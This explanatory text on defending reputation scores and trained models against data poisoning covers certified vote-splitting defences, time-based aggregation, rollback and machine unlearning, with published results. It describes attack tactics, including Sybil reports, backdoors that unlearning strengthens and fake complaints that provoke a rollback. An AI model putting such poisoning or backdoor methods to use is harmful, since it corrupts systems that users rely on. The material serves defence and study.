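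All three schemes need a central operator who knows some of the answers. The combined scheme uses ten known answers at the start and about 20 more for every 100 real questions. Ten answers are also a small sample, so an honest agent who is right 80 per cent of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of getting six or fewer right and starting with a trust score of 0.36 or less.

A marketplace would need goods or services whose quality it had already verified, and raters who couldn't tell they were being tested. Giving each of the 3,073 reviewers on Base ten tasks of their own would take 30,730 verified tasks. Reusing the same ten for everyone would take much less work, but reviewers could share the answers.

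### Waiting before learning

Kloft and Laskov's proposal to hold new data back for a day gives the platform time to check it. During that day, the platform can look for accounts with a common funder, contact customers or collect enough reports to recognise a campaign. Without such checks, the delay only postpones the damage. An attacker who wants a low score on the day of a big sale can submit the false reports earlier if the date is known in advance.

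Delay is harmful when a seller's conduct really changes. Suppose a seller with a long spotless record under the beta score with λ = 0.9 makes five sales a day and starts cheating every customer. If customers report and the model learns immediately, the score falls below 0.5 after seven reports. If the model holds each report for 14 days, the seller cheats about 77 customers before that happens. The platform could limit this harm by withholding the seller's payments while it checks the complaints.

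There is little direct evidence on how much a delay would reduce accuracy, but *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) provides a related measurement. It trained models to predict which section of the news site HuffPost had published a headline. A model trained on the latest month of headlines was right 54.1 per cent of the time, compared with 53.2 per cent for one trained on the latest twelve months. The difference was much larger for some sections. Including the older months lowered accuracy on world news from 59.0 to 25.6 per cent but raised accuracy on travel from 52.3 to 62.3 per cent. Old data can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on subjects that change quickly and improve it on stable subjects that need more examples. However, the test mixed old data with new, whereas a delay would remove the newest data.

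### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Testing and waiting make an attack harder but guarantee nothing about a particular decision. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a method that does, in four steps:

1. Apply a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any record into a number, and use the number to assign each record to one of k parts. The assignment depends only on the record itself, so an attacker can't move honest records to other parts by adding false ones.
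2. Train a separate model on each part. The training must be repeatable, so that the same data always produce the same model.
3. Let every model vote on each new case, and go with the majority.
4. Calculate from the margin how many false records it would take to reverse the result.

Suppose a platform splits its sales records into 50 parts and trains a model on each, and 35 of the models classify a new seller as safe while 15 classify the seller as risky. An added false record goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Nine added records, whatever they contain, can at worst make the vote 26 to 24, and the seller is still classified as safe. Ten could make it 25 to 25, and the outcome would then depend on the rule for ties.

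If n₁ is the number of votes for the winner and n₂ the number for the runner-up, the certified number is

(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Here that is (35 − 15 − 1)/2 = 9.5, or nine. Changing an existing record counts as two changes, because it removes one record and adds another, and the two may be in different parts. The same vote therefore tolerates only four altered records.

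The certificate means that nine false records can't change the decision. The decision can still be wrong, because 35 models can make the same mistake.

More parts allow a larger margin, but each model then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured the cost on three sets of images:

| Task | Training images | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
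| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

On the photographs, splitting the data into 250 parts instead of 50 made the models so much worse that the margins shrank. Even with 50 parts, the method tolerated only nine changes to the 50,000 training images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a later version that improves the guarantee by using each record in several models.

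The results are much better if the attacker can only change labels, because every model can then use the features of all the records, together with the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, the predictions for half the photographs would stay the same even if 392 labels were changed, and accuracy was 89.0 per cent. This would suit a platform that records each sale itself and relies on customers only to say how it went. It wouldn't cover invented sales between Sybil accounts, because those add new records.

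According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. This is an advantage over a clean reference set, which can miss backdoors.

In a reputation model, however, the certificate covers only the models' training data. If a feature is the seller's dispute rate, an attacker can file false disputes to raise it, and all 50 models will use the false figure. The method also needs plenty of data. A platform can split the records of a whole marketplace into 50 parts, but a typical AI agent has only a handful of ratings, which is too few to split.

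### Unlimited accounts and limited time

The certificate in the example covers only nine false records, and an attacker may be able to submit thousands. The platform could hash the account name instead of the record, so that all of an account's reports go into the same part. Nine dishonest accounts could then not change the decision, however many reports each submitted. But no certificate that counts records or accounts covers an attacker who can create as many as they like. On average, 80 accounts would reach about 40 of the 50 parts, and an attacker who knew the hash function could choose account names to reach particular parts.

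Wang and Feizi measure an attack by its earliness, which is the time from the first poisoned record to the end of data collection, and its duration, which is the time from the first poisoned record to the last. Their guarantee assumes that attackers can't backdate records, which is reasonable for a public ledger that timestamps each entry when it arrives.

The defence trains one new model each period, such as a month, on the data from the last n periods. The latest k models then vote. Older models are not retrained, so most of the extra computation comes from running them.

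Suppose n = 1 and k = 24, and 20 of the 24 monthly models classify a seller as safe, while the four oldest classify it as unsafe. An attack that began within the last seven months could have changed only the seven newest models, however many false reports the attacker sent. Without the attack, the vote would therefore still have been at least 13 to 11 in the seller's favour. If the attack began eight months ago, the vote without it could have been tied.

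An attack that lasted any seven consecutive months also can't reverse this result. If each model learned from three months of data instead of one, a single month of false reports would affect three models, and the limit on duration would fall to five months. The limit on earliness would stay at seven, because a model trained before the attack began can't contain its data.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017. With one month of data per model and 24 models in the vote, the defence lost little accuracy. They report that the defence provably withstood attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or had lasted up to 6 to 9 months, for a sizeable share of the headlines that an undefended model gets right. When the data may already contain poison, the calculation gives the minimum length of a past attack that could have changed the result.

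The guarantee also limits honest evidence. If seven months of false reports can't reverse a vote, seven months of true reports about a new kind of fraud can't either. The ERC-8004 registry, which opened in January 2026, doesn't yet have 24 months of data. An attacker who steadily poisons the data for more than a year can also defeat the scheme.

### Removing false reports from a score

After discovering an attack, the platform needs to know which accounts sent the false reports, when those reports arrived and which versions of the model learned from them. It therefore has to keep the original reports, with their sources and arrival times, and save regular copies of the model.

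If the beta score doesn't use forgetting, the platform can repair it by subtracting the false reports from the counts. With forgetting, subtraction isn't enough. Suppose seven false bad reports have lowered a spotless seller's score from 0.92 to 0.48 at λ = 0.9. Removing their weight from the bad count raises the score only to 0.85, because each false report also reduced the weight of the earlier good ones. To restore 0.92, the platform has to return to the counts from before the attack and replay the honest reports that followed.

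Replaying also works for learned rater weights and trained models. The platform restores the last copy made before the attack and retrains it on the honest data received since. The result is the same as if the attack had never happened, provided the platform has found every false report and can reproduce its training exactly. Restoring the copy without replaying is faster but discards everything honest users have reported since. A dishonest seller could exploit this by paying obviously fake accounts to post false complaints about the seller, hoping the platform will restore an earlier model and lose the genuine complaints too.

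*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes SISA, a training method that splits the data into parts and keeps each record's influence within one of them, so that deleting a record doesn't require retraining the whole model. With 50 equal parts, removing one dishonest account means retraining on about 2 per cent of the data. If 80 fake accounts are spread across 40 parts, removing them means retraining on about 80 per cent. Splitting by month would work better against a short campaign, because it affects only a few months however many accounts take part.

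### Unlearning

Full retraining can be too expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen records by adjusting the finished model instead. A simple method reverses the usual training step:

θ ← θ + α∇ℓ,

where ∇ℓ is calculated on the poisoned records and α sets the size of the step. This makes the model's predictions on those records worse. It doesn't return the model to its earlier state, because the coefficients have changed since it first learned from them.

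*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies this method to models that summarise text. To limit damage to the model, it takes at most 50 small steps and, after every ten, tests the model on 500 clean examples. If the score falls below 95 per cent of the original, it restores the previous copy. Removing about 1,000 poisoned examples took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor and barely lowered the quality of ordinary summaries.

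*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) reports broader and less encouraging tests of eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The tests gave each method a complete list of the poisoned records, which a real platform would rarely have. The attacks were designed to lower overall accuracy, cause particular mistakes or plant a backdoor. None of the methods could undo all the attacks, even with a fairly large computing budget.

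Pawelczyk and colleagues used a fourth, harmless attack to measure how much of the deleted data's influence remained after unlearning. They added random noise to some training examples and kept a copy of the noise. A model trained on those examples is slightly correlated with the noise. Retraining without them would remove the correlation, so any that remains after unlearning shows that the model still contains a trace of the deleted data. They conclude that current unlearning methods offer limited benefit over retraining.

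Poisoning is hard to undo because the platform has to remove the behaviour that the poisoned records caused as well as the model's memory of them. *Position* (2026) points out that a model may stop reproducing the deleted records and still behave as the attacker intended. In *MUBox* (2025), the results varied with the type and size of the attack. One method maintained the model's accuracy when it had to remove 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when it had to remove 5,000.

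### When some of the poison remains

A platform will usually find only some of the false records. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports tests in which an attacker had manipulated 1 per cent of the training data. Even when the defenders knew 80 per cent of the manipulated records and retrained from scratch without them, the harm remained. In a set of 50,000 records, they would have removed 400 of the 500 false ones and left 100. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the remaining poison reintroduces the backdoor into the new model.

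Unlearning sometimes works better than retraining. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a simple backdoor when the defenders knew only 10 per cent of the manipulated records. Schoepf and Foster developed a version that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. But all of a backdoor's records share one distinctive trigger, and false reports about many different sellers may have no such feature in common. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods get worse quickly when defenders know less than 80 per cent of the manipulated data.

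Attackers can also exploit repairs. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), the attacker hides a trigger in two groups of training data that train the model to respond to it in opposite ways, which keeps the backdoor weak. When the model later unlearns clean data related to one group, the opposing effect weakens and the backdoor gets stronger. In some tests, its success rate more than doubled. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned records that make later unlearning take much more time and computation. A platform that lets users delete their own reports should therefore test the model after each repair as carefully as after any other update.
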